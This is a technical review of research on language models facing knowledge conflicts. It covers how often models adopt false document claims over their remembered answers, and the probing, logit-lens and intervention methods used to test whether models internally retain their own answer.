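# Internal evidence that language models retain their own answer while outputting a document's

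## The question and how activations are read

A large language model answers factual questions from knowledge stored in its weights during training and from any text that a user or search tool has put in the prompt. The two usually agree. When they disagree, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. Suppose a prompt contains a passage stating that the capital of France is London, followed by the question "What is the capital of France?", and the model answers "London". When asked the same question without the passage, the model answers "Paris".

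Here "Paris" is the remembered answer, which papers call the parametric answer because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights. "London" is the document's answer, which papers call the contextual answer. The output alone doesn't show what happened to "Paris" while the model was producing "London". The model may never have retrieved it, or may have retrieved it only for a stronger signal from the document to override it, or some part of the computation may still mark "Paris" as the true capital while the output repeats the document. These possibilities would produce the same output but different activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a text.

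### Establishing the remembered answer, then contradicting it

The obvious way to find a model's remembered answer is to ask the question with no document in the prompt, but that answer may be wrong or unstable. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), five models were asked 450 such questions about films, books and people, and they got between 40% and 62% right. When a model goes along with a false document on one of the remaining questions, it gives up an answer that was already wrong and perhaps little better than a guess, which is different from giving up a correct answer such as "Paris".

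Stricter studies therefore keep only questions that models answer reliably. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, counted a fact as remembered only if the model gave the same answer under several wordings of the question and also rejected the alternative. They did so because models tend to answer yes to whatever a yes/no question proposes. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, kept only the questions that every model in their study answered correctly at least 80% of the time, which left 86 of the original 150.

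The next step is to create the contradiction, and there are two main ways to do it. The older one takes a real passage and swaps a name. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) automated this with a program that finds the answer in the passage and replaces every occurrence with another entity. In one example, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. The examples made this way from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, are known as NQSwap. Longpre and colleagues counted an answer as remembered if the model gave it correctly when shown the unaltered passage, which is a weaker test of memory than asking without a document. The review *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) called this method, entity substitution, the most popular way to build conflicts, and noted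 that it can damage the passage's grammar.

Swapping a name can harm a passage's grammar, but the bigger problem is that the rest of the text still describes the original entity. If London replaces Paris, for example, the passage describes a London that lies on the Seine and has an Eiffel Tower. Human graders in the Longpre study rated 84% of ordinary swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. They rated 16% fluent when the program deliberately substituted an entity of the wrong type, such as the United Nations for Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven.

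The second method avoids leftover details that fit the original answer by writing a whole passage in support of the false one. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to build the dataset ConflictQA. According to Jeripity Venkata, the models tested adopted the false answer in about 96% of cases. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference from earlier results, where models kept their own answers more often, to coherence, because a passage with a swapped name still fits the original name and a model can detect the mismatch. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it on matched passages, and the two studies also used very different models.

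### How often models follow the document

As of 2026, language models asked a plain question after a single false statement nearly always give the statement's answer. Jeripity Venkata put one confident false sentence before each question, then repeated the test under two other conditions. In one, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In the other, run on 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

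| Model | False sentence, then question | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Each cell shows the share of questions on which the model adopted the document's answer. Llama's lower figure in the first column comes mostly from famous facts, where it followed the false sentence 72% of the time, compared with 94.7% for obscure ones. These results come from one independent author and mostly cover trivia about creative works, and a single sentence is a minimal document. Still, the drop across the columns is too large to be noise. Given the same false sentence, GPT-5.5 went from almost always adopting the false answer to almost never doing so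 when the instruction changed.

Sun and colleagues also found that the result depends on the task, but the model did worse in their test. They gave GPT-5.2 a full passage and told it to rely on its own knowledge. Accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with the remembered answer, 71.8% when it conflicted implausibly, and 33.7% when it conflicted plausibly. A similar instruction had worked well for GPT-5.5 against a single sentence, but it failed most of the time for GPT-5.2 against a plausible conflicting passage. The models and prompts also differ (only the GPT-5.5 prompt explicitly warned about errors), so it is hard to say how much the quality of the passage contributed.

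*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest count, covering 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by a claim that the prompt attributed to either a document or the user. Models that had been right on their own kept their answer 31% of the time on average when a document made a wrong claim, and 41% of the time when the user did. Documents influenced answers more than users did in 39 of 54 pairings of model and dataset. However, one of the two datasets consists of arithmetic word problems, which a model works out on the spot instead of recalling the answer, so only part of this result concerns memory of the kind in the Paris example.

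In other tests, models sometimes kept the answer they had learned instead of taking the document's. The models that Longpre and colleagues trained in 2021 returned to the original answer on up to 20% of swapped passages after training on Natural Questions, and on up to 75% after training on news questions. The tendency grew with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Newer models still rely on memory in some cases. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) asked models to reason from a premise that contradicts what they learned, as in "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" On yes/no questions about cause and effect with such premises, the accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-5 fell to about 50%, which is chance. Repeating a false premise is evidently much easier than working out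 its consequences. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, models mostly took the document's answer, but did so less on FaithEval, a benchmark whose passages directly contradict common knowledge. GPT and Claude kept to memory more than the other models did. These results differ from the 98% and 99% in the table, probably because Luo and colleagues kept only questions the models reliably knew and used multiple choice, which lists the remembered answer among the options.

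The highest of these document-following rates come from closed commercial models, whose activations outside researchers cannot read. Most internal studies use open models of 27 billion parameters or fewer. Their findings may not apply to the closed models, since the two open models in the table behaved quite differently from the three closed ones in the right-hand column.

### The tools

The definitions below follow *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks.

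A language model is a stack of layers. At each token position runs a vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. Attn(ℓ) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. MLP(ℓ) is the contribution of a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Because each layer adds to the vector and does not overwrite it, a contribution that favours "Paris" could remain in the sum after a later layer adds a larger one that favours "London". A later layer can also cancel an earlier contribution by adding its exact negative, so experiments are needed to show whether the "Paris" contribution remains.

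A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. In the simplest, linear form it computes

ŷ = g(W·h + b)

where the researcher fits W and b on labelled examples and g turns the result into a prediction. To build a conflict probe, one collects activations from many prompts with contradicting passages and many with agreeing ones, fits the classifier on part of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. Zhao and colleagues trained a probe of this sort on the residual stream.

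The logit lens needs no training. At the top of the stack the model multiplies its final vector by an output matrix U, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The lens applies the same matrix early:

scores(ℓ) = U·h(ℓ)

If "Paris" ranks first at layer 20 and "London" ranks first at layer 32, the readout shows that the model's prediction changed between those layers. But middle layers may not use the format that the output matrix is trained to decode, so a word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the information is absent. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer to reduce this mismatch.

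Probes and lenses only read. Activation patching intervenes: the researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces some activations with those from another run, and lets the computation continue. The effect is

effect = M(original run) − M(patched run)

where M is a number computed from the output, for example the score of "London" minus the score of "Paris". One might run the question with the false passage, insert at a chosen layer the vector from the run without it, and see how far the balance tips towards "Paris".

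Steering also changes activations, but with a fixed direction in place of a transplant:

h′ = h + α·v

The vector v is often a difference between two average activations, such as the average over prompts where the model kept its remembered answer minus the average over prompts where it gave the document's. The number α sets the strength. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction has some causal influence on it. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector may alter several things at once and may work through pathways the model does not normally use.

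### Why an accurate probe can mislead

Suppose a conflict probe reaches 95% on prompts it has not seen. There are two innocent ways to get there.

A probe may have learned a property that only correlates with the one of interest. If every passage that contradicts the model's answer was made by swapping names, and every passage that agrees with it is an unedited original, a probe can score well by detecting awkward prose. It would flag a passage that places London on the Seine, but also a badly edited passage that correctly names Paris. It might miss a fluent passage that contradicts the model's answer.

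The probe may also supply the answer itself. For example, a probe might be trained to output the capital of whatever country a question mentions. The activations over "France" surely identify France, so with enough examples the probe itself can learn to map them to "Paris", even if the model never retrieved the capital. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their material.

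Their remedy, the control task, measures the skill separately. In the original setting, where probes predicted parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. Nothing in the model can encode labels that the experimenter has just made up, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. What counts is then the difference:

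selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control provides very little evidence about what the activations encode. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer simple probes. For the capitals, one control would be to assign each country a random city and test whether the probe learns those pairs as easily. Testing the probe on countries absent from its training examples also helps.

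*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need baselines but objected to fixed random labels, because they create a rather trivial task that does not resemble language and is best solved by pure memorisation. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead scored a probe by both how accurately and how compactly it can extract the property.

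Random labels also don't address the awkward-prose problem, which needs a control that targets the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control of this kind. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched. Success depends partly on how early in the reasoning an activation comes, so a probe could score above chance using position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps position as informative as before but removes any other link between activations and labels. The real probes still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. The counterpart for knowledge conflicts would be to match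 the passages for fluency, so that only the contradiction differs.

Even a probe that passes such tests shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by deleting the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues note that an unchanged output is inconclusive, because the model may store the same information elsewhere.

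### Five claims

"The model still knows it is Paris" can mean at least five things, each of which calls for its own evidence:

1. The conflict is detectable. Some readout separates prompts whose passage contradicts the remembered answer from prompts whose passage agrees with it.
2. The source of the answer is predictable. Before the model writes anything, its activations indicate whether the remembered answer or the document's will come out.
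3. The remembered answer is decodable. A readout recovers "Paris" from the very run in which the model writes "London".
4. The remembered answer can be restored. A change to the activations makes the model write "Paris" with the passage still in the prompt.
5. The model still represents the remembered answer as true. While it writes "London", its activations mark "Paris" as the correct capital and "London" as an incorrect one.

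Only the claim about truth would justify saying that a model retains its own answer while outputting the document's. The other claims can all be true even if that one is false.

A signal that the passage differs from the stored association does not show which answer the model retains. The same signal would appear in a model that had detected the mismatch and switched entirely to the passage's answer, London.

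Jeripity Venkata found that Llama 4 Maverick resists false sentences about famous facts more than those about obscure ones. A probe that used only how famous the subject is would therefore beat chance at predicting whether Llama gives its own answer or the document's, without any information about the answer itself.

Decoding "Paris" is more impressive, but the readout does not show why the word is there. "Paris" appears with "France" in many sentences, and a model may activate it as an association, as a second-choice answer, or as the claim the passage denies. "London" can be decoded from the same run, so if decoding a word showed that the model held it true, the model would hold both answers true.

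Restoration has a different weakness, which is that it can succeed even if the original run's activations did not contain "Paris". The passage doesn't change the weights, so the model can still get from "France" to "Paris", and an intervention may simply restart that computation. A patch from the run without the passage may instead bring "Paris" in from that run, in which case its success would not show what the original run contained. Instructing the model to use its own knowledge is also a form of restoration. It shows that the fact is still in the weights, but not what the activations held when the model was saying "London".

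To test the claim about truth, researchers use truth probes, which they train to separate true statements from false ones. (Some papers call them belief probes, but that name is disputed.) They apply a probe after the false passage and check whether it still rates "The capital of France is Paris" as true and the London version as false. All the difficulties with probes apply here too. In addition, what is true and what the surrounding text supports coincide in most training examples, so a probe could have learned either. Distinguishing the two requires a passage like the one about London, in which the text supports a false statement.

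## Probes that detect a conflict or predict which source the answer will follow

A classifier with two outputs is enough to test two of the five claims: that a conflict is detectable and that the source of the answer is predictable. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) tested both on Llama3-8B, an open model with 32 layers and 8 billion parameters. Later studies share much of their design, including its weaknesses.

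### A signal in the middle layers

The questions came from NQSwap, in which every question has an original passage and a copy with the answer's name swapped. Zhao and colleagues first asked the model each question without a passage to obtain its remembered answer. They then built prompts that paired questions with passages that agree with that answer (the supporting set) or contradict it (the conflicting set). Every prompt included three worked examples to show the answer format.

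For each prompt they recorded the activations at the last token, because the model computes the first word of its answer from the vector at that position. At every layer they then fitted a linear probe by logistic regression. Training minimised

−log P(correct label) + λ·‖W‖₁

where W is the list of the probe's weights and λ = 0.0003. The second term charges the probe for the total size of its weights, which favours probes that use few components. Zhao and colleagues trained every probe 20 times from different random seeds, and no question appeared in both the training and the test data.

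In the lowest layers the probe did no better than chance. Its accuracy started to rise at about layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layers 13 and 14, and fell slightly towards the last layers. Zhao and colleagues also probed the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Above layer 14, these probes were clearly less accurate than those on the residual stream, which suggests that the later layers pass the signal on without adding to it. The older Llama2-7B showed the same pattern on NQSwap, ConflictQA and a third set of misleading passages called Macnoise.

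### Odd text or contradicted memory

The probe behind the 90% result may be detecting odd text rather than a disagreement with the model's own memory, because in NQSwap only the conflicting passages have swapped names. If a passage puts London on the Seine, for example, the model could pick up the mismatch from general associations between the names, without retrieving any answer to the question.

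A probe for odd text would also start at chance in the lowest layers, so the chance-level accuracy there isn't evidence against this explanation. The last token of the prompt is presumably the same in both sets, and its vector contains nothing about the passage until attention heads copy information from earlier positions.

The signal also appeared on ConflictQA, whose conflicting passages have no leftover details from a swap, so damage from swapping names is unlikely to be the full explanation. However, Zhao and colleagues trained a new probe on each dataset and did not test the NQSwap probe on ConflictQA. Each probe could therefore have used any difference between conflicting and supporting passages in its own dataset, and a passage written to argue for a falsehood may well differ in style from one that supports the truth.

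There are at least three ways to separate the explanations. The easiest is to run the probe on questions that the model cannot answer without a passage. A swapped passage is just as odd for those questions, but the model has no answer of its own for it to contradict, so if the probe still detects a conflict, it is responding to the text. Zhao and colleagues had the model's answers without a passage, which this comparison requires, but did not report the comparison.

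Another control is to edit the supporting passages as well. For example, one could insert "Paris" into a passage about another city, so that the text damaged by editing agrees with the model's memory.

The cleanest control would be to train one copy of a model on an invented fact, leave the fact out of another copy's training, and show both copies the same contradicting passage, so that only their memory differs. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) used a similar design to study conflicts between facts in a model's weights. It fine-tuned models such as GPT2-XL on biographies of invented people, some of which contained contradictory facts, for instance about where a person went to university. Models with and without the contradiction both moved towards a confident answer through successive layers, but the conflicted model became uncertain in the last few. No document was involved, so the result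 doesn't validate Zhao and colleagues' probe, but the method would also work for conflicts between memory and a document.

None of the probing studies in this section ran any of the three controls for a contradicting document. Among studies that use documents, *MemoReason* (2026) comes closest. Its paired templates separate the effect of a familiar name from the effect of a contradiction, but it measures only the models' answers.

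### Did the signal come from the cases where the model resisted?

Another problem is that the conflicting set mixes prompts where the model followed the passage with prompts where it kept its remembered answer. Only the prompts where it followed the passage bear on whether a model retains "Paris" while writing "London", and the signal might be concentrated in the others. Written answers show a similar pattern. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, every model that mentioned the conflict in its answer was more likely to keep its remembered answer.

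Pooling the followed and resisted passages might make the probe look better than it is, but it probably doesn't account for the whole result. Suppose each set contains 100 prompts and the model resisted 20 of the conflicting passages. At 90% accuracy, the probe makes 20 mistakes. Even if it caught every resisted passage and all its mistakes were missed conflicts, it would still have caught 60 of the 80 passages the model followed. A probe that missed every followed passage could reach 90% only if the model resisted at least 80 of the 100. Reporting the probe's accuracy separately for followed and resisted passages would test this directly. Zhao and colleagues split their next experiment this way but gave only the pooled figure for the conflict probe.

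### Outdated functions in code

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, studied knowledge conflicts in programming, where they arise naturally because software libraries change after a model's training ends. They gave Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters a Python task and noted which functions and operators each model used. In a new prompt, they then told the model that one of these had been removed, or that a function now had a replacement. If the model used the old function anyway, they counted the code as following memory. They ran a similar test with factual questions about world capitals and Olympic winners.

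Their linear probes were highly accurate within each kind of task. On the factual questions, accuracy in the 8B model rose from 66% in the bottom layer to over 99% in the top one. On code, it passed 96% by layer 3 and reached 100% by layer 12, and in the 3B model it reached 100% at layer 4. The conflicting statements come from a few templates with phrases such as "deprecated and removed", so near-perfect accuracy in such early layers suggests that the probes are recognising the wording rather than the conflict.

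The probe also may not predict which source the answer will follow. Bae and colleagues describe its labels as the source that the response relies on, but their data counts list "conflict" and "true" statements. Conflict statements make up 67% of the factual set, and the probe's accuracy in the bottom layer is almost exactly the same, as it would be if the probe labeled every statement "conflict". This suggests that the probe detects conflicting statements, like Zhao and colleagues' probe, rather than predicting the answer's source.

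Even if the labels had recorded which source the answer followed, a probe could predict most of them just by distinguishing questions about capitals from questions about Olympic winners. The 8B model followed a false statement about a capital at most 2.4% of the time, but followed one about an Olympic winner between 65% and 77% of the time.

### Conflict in long reasoning about images and text

A probe can read a vector at each token a model writes, rather than just one at the end of the prompt. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, did this with three open models of 7 to 11 billion parameters that take images and text and reason at length before answering. Their probe has four outputs: conflict between image and text, between image and memory, between text and memory, and no conflict. They collected about 7,500 reasoning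 traces, trained the probe on about 6,000 and tested it on the rest.

The text-against-memory cases are closest to the Paris example. To create them, Tang and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and added a list of wrong answers to the prompt. They asked the model whether these were the reason and told it to use its own knowledge if not. GPT-5 then split each response into short claims and labelled them. A claim counted as a text-against-memory conflict if it showed the model accepting something false from the prompt. Three human annotators checked a tenth of the labels across the whole dataset and agreed closely with one another (Cohen's kappa was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

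This design partly addresses the altered-text problem, because conflict tokens and ordinary tokens appear in the same response and the prompt is equally odd for both. On this harder comparison, the probe correctly classified 88.7% of ordinary tokens but missed 46.6% of conflict tokens. Its average success rate across the two groups is 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Elsewhere in the results, the numbers are much higher, with the linear probes reaching an area under the ROC curve of 93.2% to 98.8% overall and 98.4% to 98.6% for text against memory. These figures use the highest probe score within each claim, so they depend on knowing where a claim starts and ends, which GPT-5 determined after the response was complete. The text-against-memory figure was 92.0% to 96.9% when calculated over all individual tokens.

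Even the token figures probably depend partly on how the data was constructed. Each type of conflict has its own question source and prompt template, so a probe can separate text-against-memory cases from the others by recognising a TruthfulQA prompt. That would help explain why identification of this type was 100% correct for two of the models when Tang and colleagues added up the token predictions over a whole response. They argue that consistent results across three models count against an artefact. But the prompts for all three were constructed the same way, and two of the models derive from the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL. A better test would use the same questions for all three types of conflict.

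The labels also don't match the definition of a remembered answer, because they compare each claim with TruthfulQA's correct answer rather than with what the model says when the prompt contains no wrong answers. TruthfulQA is designed around misconceptions that models may have absorbed in training, so for some questions the false answer in the prompt may be the one the model remembers. The label "conflict" would then mark a case where the prompt and memory agree.

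### Predicting the source

Zhao and colleagues' other probe used only the conflicting prompts and predicted whether the model would give the document's answer or the remembered one. Both classes contain swapped passages, so the probe can't separate them just by detecting odd text. Accuracy rose gradually from the first layer and peaked at about layer 16, or 17 in the repeats with Llama2-7B and Macnoise.

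They also found that the shape of the residual stream differed between the two outcomes. They measured this in three ways. Kurtosis, the average of ((hᵢ − mean)/standard deviation)⁴ over the vector's components, is large when a few components are extreme. The Gini index is the measure economists use for income inequality, applied here to the sizes of the components. The Hoyer measure, for a vector with d components, is

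Hoyer(h) = (√d − ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the components' absolute values and ‖h‖₂ is the vector's ordinary length. It runs from 0, when all components are equally large, to 1, when only one is non-zero. Zhao and colleagues call a high value on these measures skewed, meaning that a few components carry most of the vector's size.

When the model was about to give the document's answer, the vectors were more skewed between layers 20 and 30 in Llama3-8B and from layer 17 in Llama2-7B. Neither ‖h‖₁ nor ‖h‖₂ differed significantly by itself. The Hoyer measure can still differ, because the two norms can vary together from prompt to prompt while their ratio shifts slightly. The skew appears in later layers than the one where the source is most predictable, so it may be a consequence of the choice of source. It could also reflect confidence, if copying a word from the passage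 gives a surer prediction than recalling one. Matching the two groups on the probability the model gives its answer would test this, but Zhao and colleagues did not do so.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, ran a stricter test of source prediction on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They took subject-relation-object facts from the ParaRel dataset and had each model complete them to get its remembered answers. They then added a false version of the fact to the prompt, using objects of the right type that the model considered least likely, and asked for the completion again. For example, one prompt states that OneDrive is owned by Toyota and ends with "OneDrive is owned by", which Mistral-7B completed with "Microsoft". They discarded outputs that matched neither answer and balanced the rest, which left about 2,000 prompts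 per model.

To stop the probe from learning quirks of one kind of fact, they sorted the relations into eight groups, such as geography, religion and media, trained on seven and tested on the eighth. The training and test sets shared no similar subjects or objects. The best result was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B at layer 15, with the probe reading the last token of the relation in the question. Activations from the attention blocks were less predictive than those from the feed-forward blocks. The averages weight each group by its size, and the groups range from 2,815 examples in geography and language to 6 in naming, so the small groups barely affect them. Results also depended on which document-following examples were kept during balancing, and changing the random seed for that step gave a standard deviation of up to 11 points.

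The probe might be detecting how famous the subject is rather than which source the model has chosen. Tighidet and colleagues found that subjects appear more often in The Pile, a large training corpus, when the model keeps its remembered answer than when it follows the false statement. To control for information about the subject, they probed the first token of the prompt, where accuracy was about 50%. But the first token represents the subject poorly. In "The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention", for example, it is "The". Elsewhere in the study, they read names at their last token, because the model has assembled the whole name by then. A fair control would probe the subject's last token in the false statement, before the model has processed the false object. If the probe could predict the source from that token, much of its accuracy would come from the subject alone.

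The false statements are also very implausible by design, so the probe might do worse on a believable document. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that they had no condition in which the statement agreed with the model's memory, and that their evidence is only correlational. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), a follow-up with the same prompts, they found that disabling a set of neurons changes the models' behaviour under conflict.

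### Separating the source from the conflict

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object to using conflicts to learn about sources. They argue that when both answers are available, a probe trained on the outcome mixes up where the answer came from with how the model resolved the disagreement. Their dataset, AttriWiki, makes only one source available at a time. They took named entities from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and used three prompts to check whether a model could recall each one. If it could, they removed every mention of the entity from the passage and asked the model to fill it in, so the answer had to come from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in, so the answer had to come from the passage.

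Text-only baseline classifiers, which saw the passages but not the activations, scored 0.65 to 0.67 on macro-F1, so some of the signal is in the wording. Macro-F1 is the average across the two classes of a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1. Probes on the activations scored between 0.84 and 0.93 at the first generated token and up to 0.96 at the last token of the entity. The first-token scores are the relevant ones for prediction, because by the last token the model has already written its answer.

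AttriWiki also has an unavoidable confound. Every answer from memory is about an entity that the model can recall and that is missing from the passage, while every answer from the passage is about an entity the model can't recall. The probe could therefore be detecting whether the answer is in the prompt. Its accuracy of 0.92 to 0.99 on two outside datasets, SQuAD and WebQuestions, doesn't rule this out, because only SQuAD's questions come with a passage. Tighidet and colleagues' benchmark provides more convincing evidence, because every prompt in it contains a false answer. The AttriWiki probe, without retraining, beat the benchmark's original probe on those conflicts. Something in the activations does seem to distinguish recalling from copying, even if the probe partly learned to detect whether the entity was familiar.

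### Whether detection comes before the decision

The conflict probe peaked at layers 13 and 14 and the source probe at about layer 16, so Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model detects the conflict first and then decides which source to use. The peaks don't establish that order, because a peak marks the layer where a linear classifier can read a label most easily, and the model may have computed the information earlier in a less readable form. The source probe was already improving before the conflict probe peaked. It was also trained only on the conflicting prompts, so it may have needed a stronger signal to reach its best accuracy.

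Even if a probe can predict at some layer which source the answer will follow, the model may not have decided by that layer. Tighidet and colleagues' probes predicted the source above chance from the false object itself, for instance at "Toyota", before the model had read the question. The model can hardly have chosen its answer by then, so the probes must be detecting something that influences the choice later, such as how well the model knows the subject or how implausible the statement is.

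Researchers could test the order by deleting the conflict direction at about layer 14 and checking whether this changes how often the model follows the document, compared with deleting a random direction of the same size. Zhao and colleagues only read activations in this study, though they later built a steering method with sparse autoencoders.

Bae and colleagues came closest to testing whether the model's decision depends on the signal the probe detects. They took the difference between the average activations on conflicting and ordinary prompts, projected it onto the probe's weights, and added or subtracted the result. The effects were small. When they used a probe trained on factual questions to steer the 8B model on code, the source changed in the intended direction 12.6% of the time. They describe this figure as an improvement over a random baseline, but their results list it as the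 plain success rate and give no figure for a random direction alongside it. On questions about capitals, the 8B model switched to its remembered answer in 20% of eligible cases and to the false statement in 1%. The decision may depend only weakly on this signal, if at all, or the probe may have found only part of it.

### Transfer across datasets and models

Bae and colleagues tested whether models have a general signal for "this contradicts what I learned" by training linear probes on conflicts in factual questions and testing them on conflicts in code. Accuracy was close to 50% at most layers. In the 8B model it rose to 63% at layer 19, 80.65% at layer 20 and 73% at layer 21, then fell back to 50% at layer 22. The 80.65% is the highest result from 32 layers, and the layer was chosen using the test results. A probe with a hidden layer, which should be able to detect any signal a linear probe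 can, got 50% at layer 20.

These accuracies also don't show that the conflict direction is absent for code. Accuracy is exactly 50.00% at many layers, and the code set is half conflicts and half true statements, so the probe was evidently giving every code prompt the same label. That happens when activations for code are shifted as a whole relative to those for factual questions, even if the conflict direction is still there. At layer 23 of the 3B model, accuracy was 28%, so the probe partly separated the two groups but reversed the labels. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the probe's threshold, would show whether a shift explains the failures, but Bae and colleagues reported only accuracy.

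| Study | What the labels record | Models | Best result | Transfer to other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, conflict probe | Supporting or conflicting passage | Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B | About 90% accuracy | Not tested; new probe for each dataset |
| Tighidet and colleagues | Remembered or document's answer given | Four models, 1.3B to 8B | 87% accuracy | The 87% is on relations absent from training |
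| Bae and colleagues | Apparently, true or conflicting statement | Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 99% on questions, 100% on code | Mostly about 50% from questions to code, 80.65% at best |
| Tang and colleagues | Type of conflict in each generated claim | Three image-and-text models, 7B to 11B | 93.2% to 98.8% area under the ROC curve, by claim | Not tested |
| Brink and colleagues | Answer withheld from or visible in the passage | Three models, 7B to 8B | 0.96 macro-F1 | 0.92 to 0.99 accuracy on two question sets; also worked on Tighidet's conflicts |

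Probes that predict which source the answer will follow have so far transferred better than probes that detect a conflict. The difference may be due more to the tasks than to the signals, since the successful transfers are between different kinds of short factual answers, while the failed one is between trivia and programs. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that a conflict probe trained on knowledge-editing data (facts rewritten to contradict the model) also works on retrieved documents.

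None of these studies moved a trained probe from one model to another. Each model arranges its activations differently, so probe weights fitted to Llama are meaningless in Mistral without some mapping between the two. The signal could still appear at a similar depth across models, but the results disagree. Zhao and colleagues' conflict signal peaked less than halfway up the 32 layers of Llama3-8B and then declined. Bae and colleagues' probe on factual questions kept improving almost to the top layer of a model of the same family and size. Tang and colleagues found their peak at layer 20 of 28 in the two 7B models and at layer 39 of 40 in the 11B model. Differences in the prompts, and in the token at which each group read the activations, may account for this, but so far there is no basis for saying that language models detect conflicts at any particular depth.

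### A conflict signal does not name the answer

Even a perfect conflict detector would not show which answer the model has stored. Probes that predict which source the answer will follow have the same limitation, because predicting that the model will output the document's answer does not identify the model's own. To identify the stored answer, a probe needs a separate output for each candidate.

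*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two k-way linear probes on questions with k options, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate. The two probes disagreed on some questions, so a probe could recover the correct answer even when the model would choose a wrong one. Using this method to study knowledge conflicts would require labeling each question with the model's remembered answer, even if that answer is wrong, because a probe trained on correct answers could learn the facts itself.

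## Reading the unspoken answer in intermediate layers

The logit lens scores every word at every layer, so in principle it could show the remembered answer, with "Paris" leading in the middle layers and "London" only in the last ones. But the best-known finding of this kind comes from prompts with misleading examples, which differ from false documents in ways that affect what the finding means.

### Right in the middle layers, wrong at the output

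In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested the conjecture that a model with bad examples in its prompt "knows the right answer, but imitates and says the wrong answer". They used few-shot prompts, which list solved examples before the item to be solved. A sentiment prompt, for instance, gives a series of film reviews, each labelled "Positive" or "Negative", and then a new review. The misleading version consistently swapped the labels, so that every positive review was labelled "Negative" and every negative review "Positive". In tasks with more than two labels, it gave each class the label of another.

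The experiments used 14 datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, inference and news topics, and 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters. The models imitated the wrong labels. With 40 examples, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, was 28 points less accurate when the labels were wrong than when they were right. On tasks with more than two labels, it also became about twice as likely to choose the specific wrong label that the examples gave to inputs of the same class, so it was copying the pattern and not just getting confused.

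Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to write its label:

scores(ℓ) = U·LayerNorm(h(ℓ))

LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, as the model itself does before applying the output matrix U. Raw lens scores often lean towards one label whatever the input is. To correct for this in a task with two labels, the researchers counted an item as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's own median across the dataset. This tests whether "Positive" gets more probability on good reviews than on bad ones, even if it ranks first on both.

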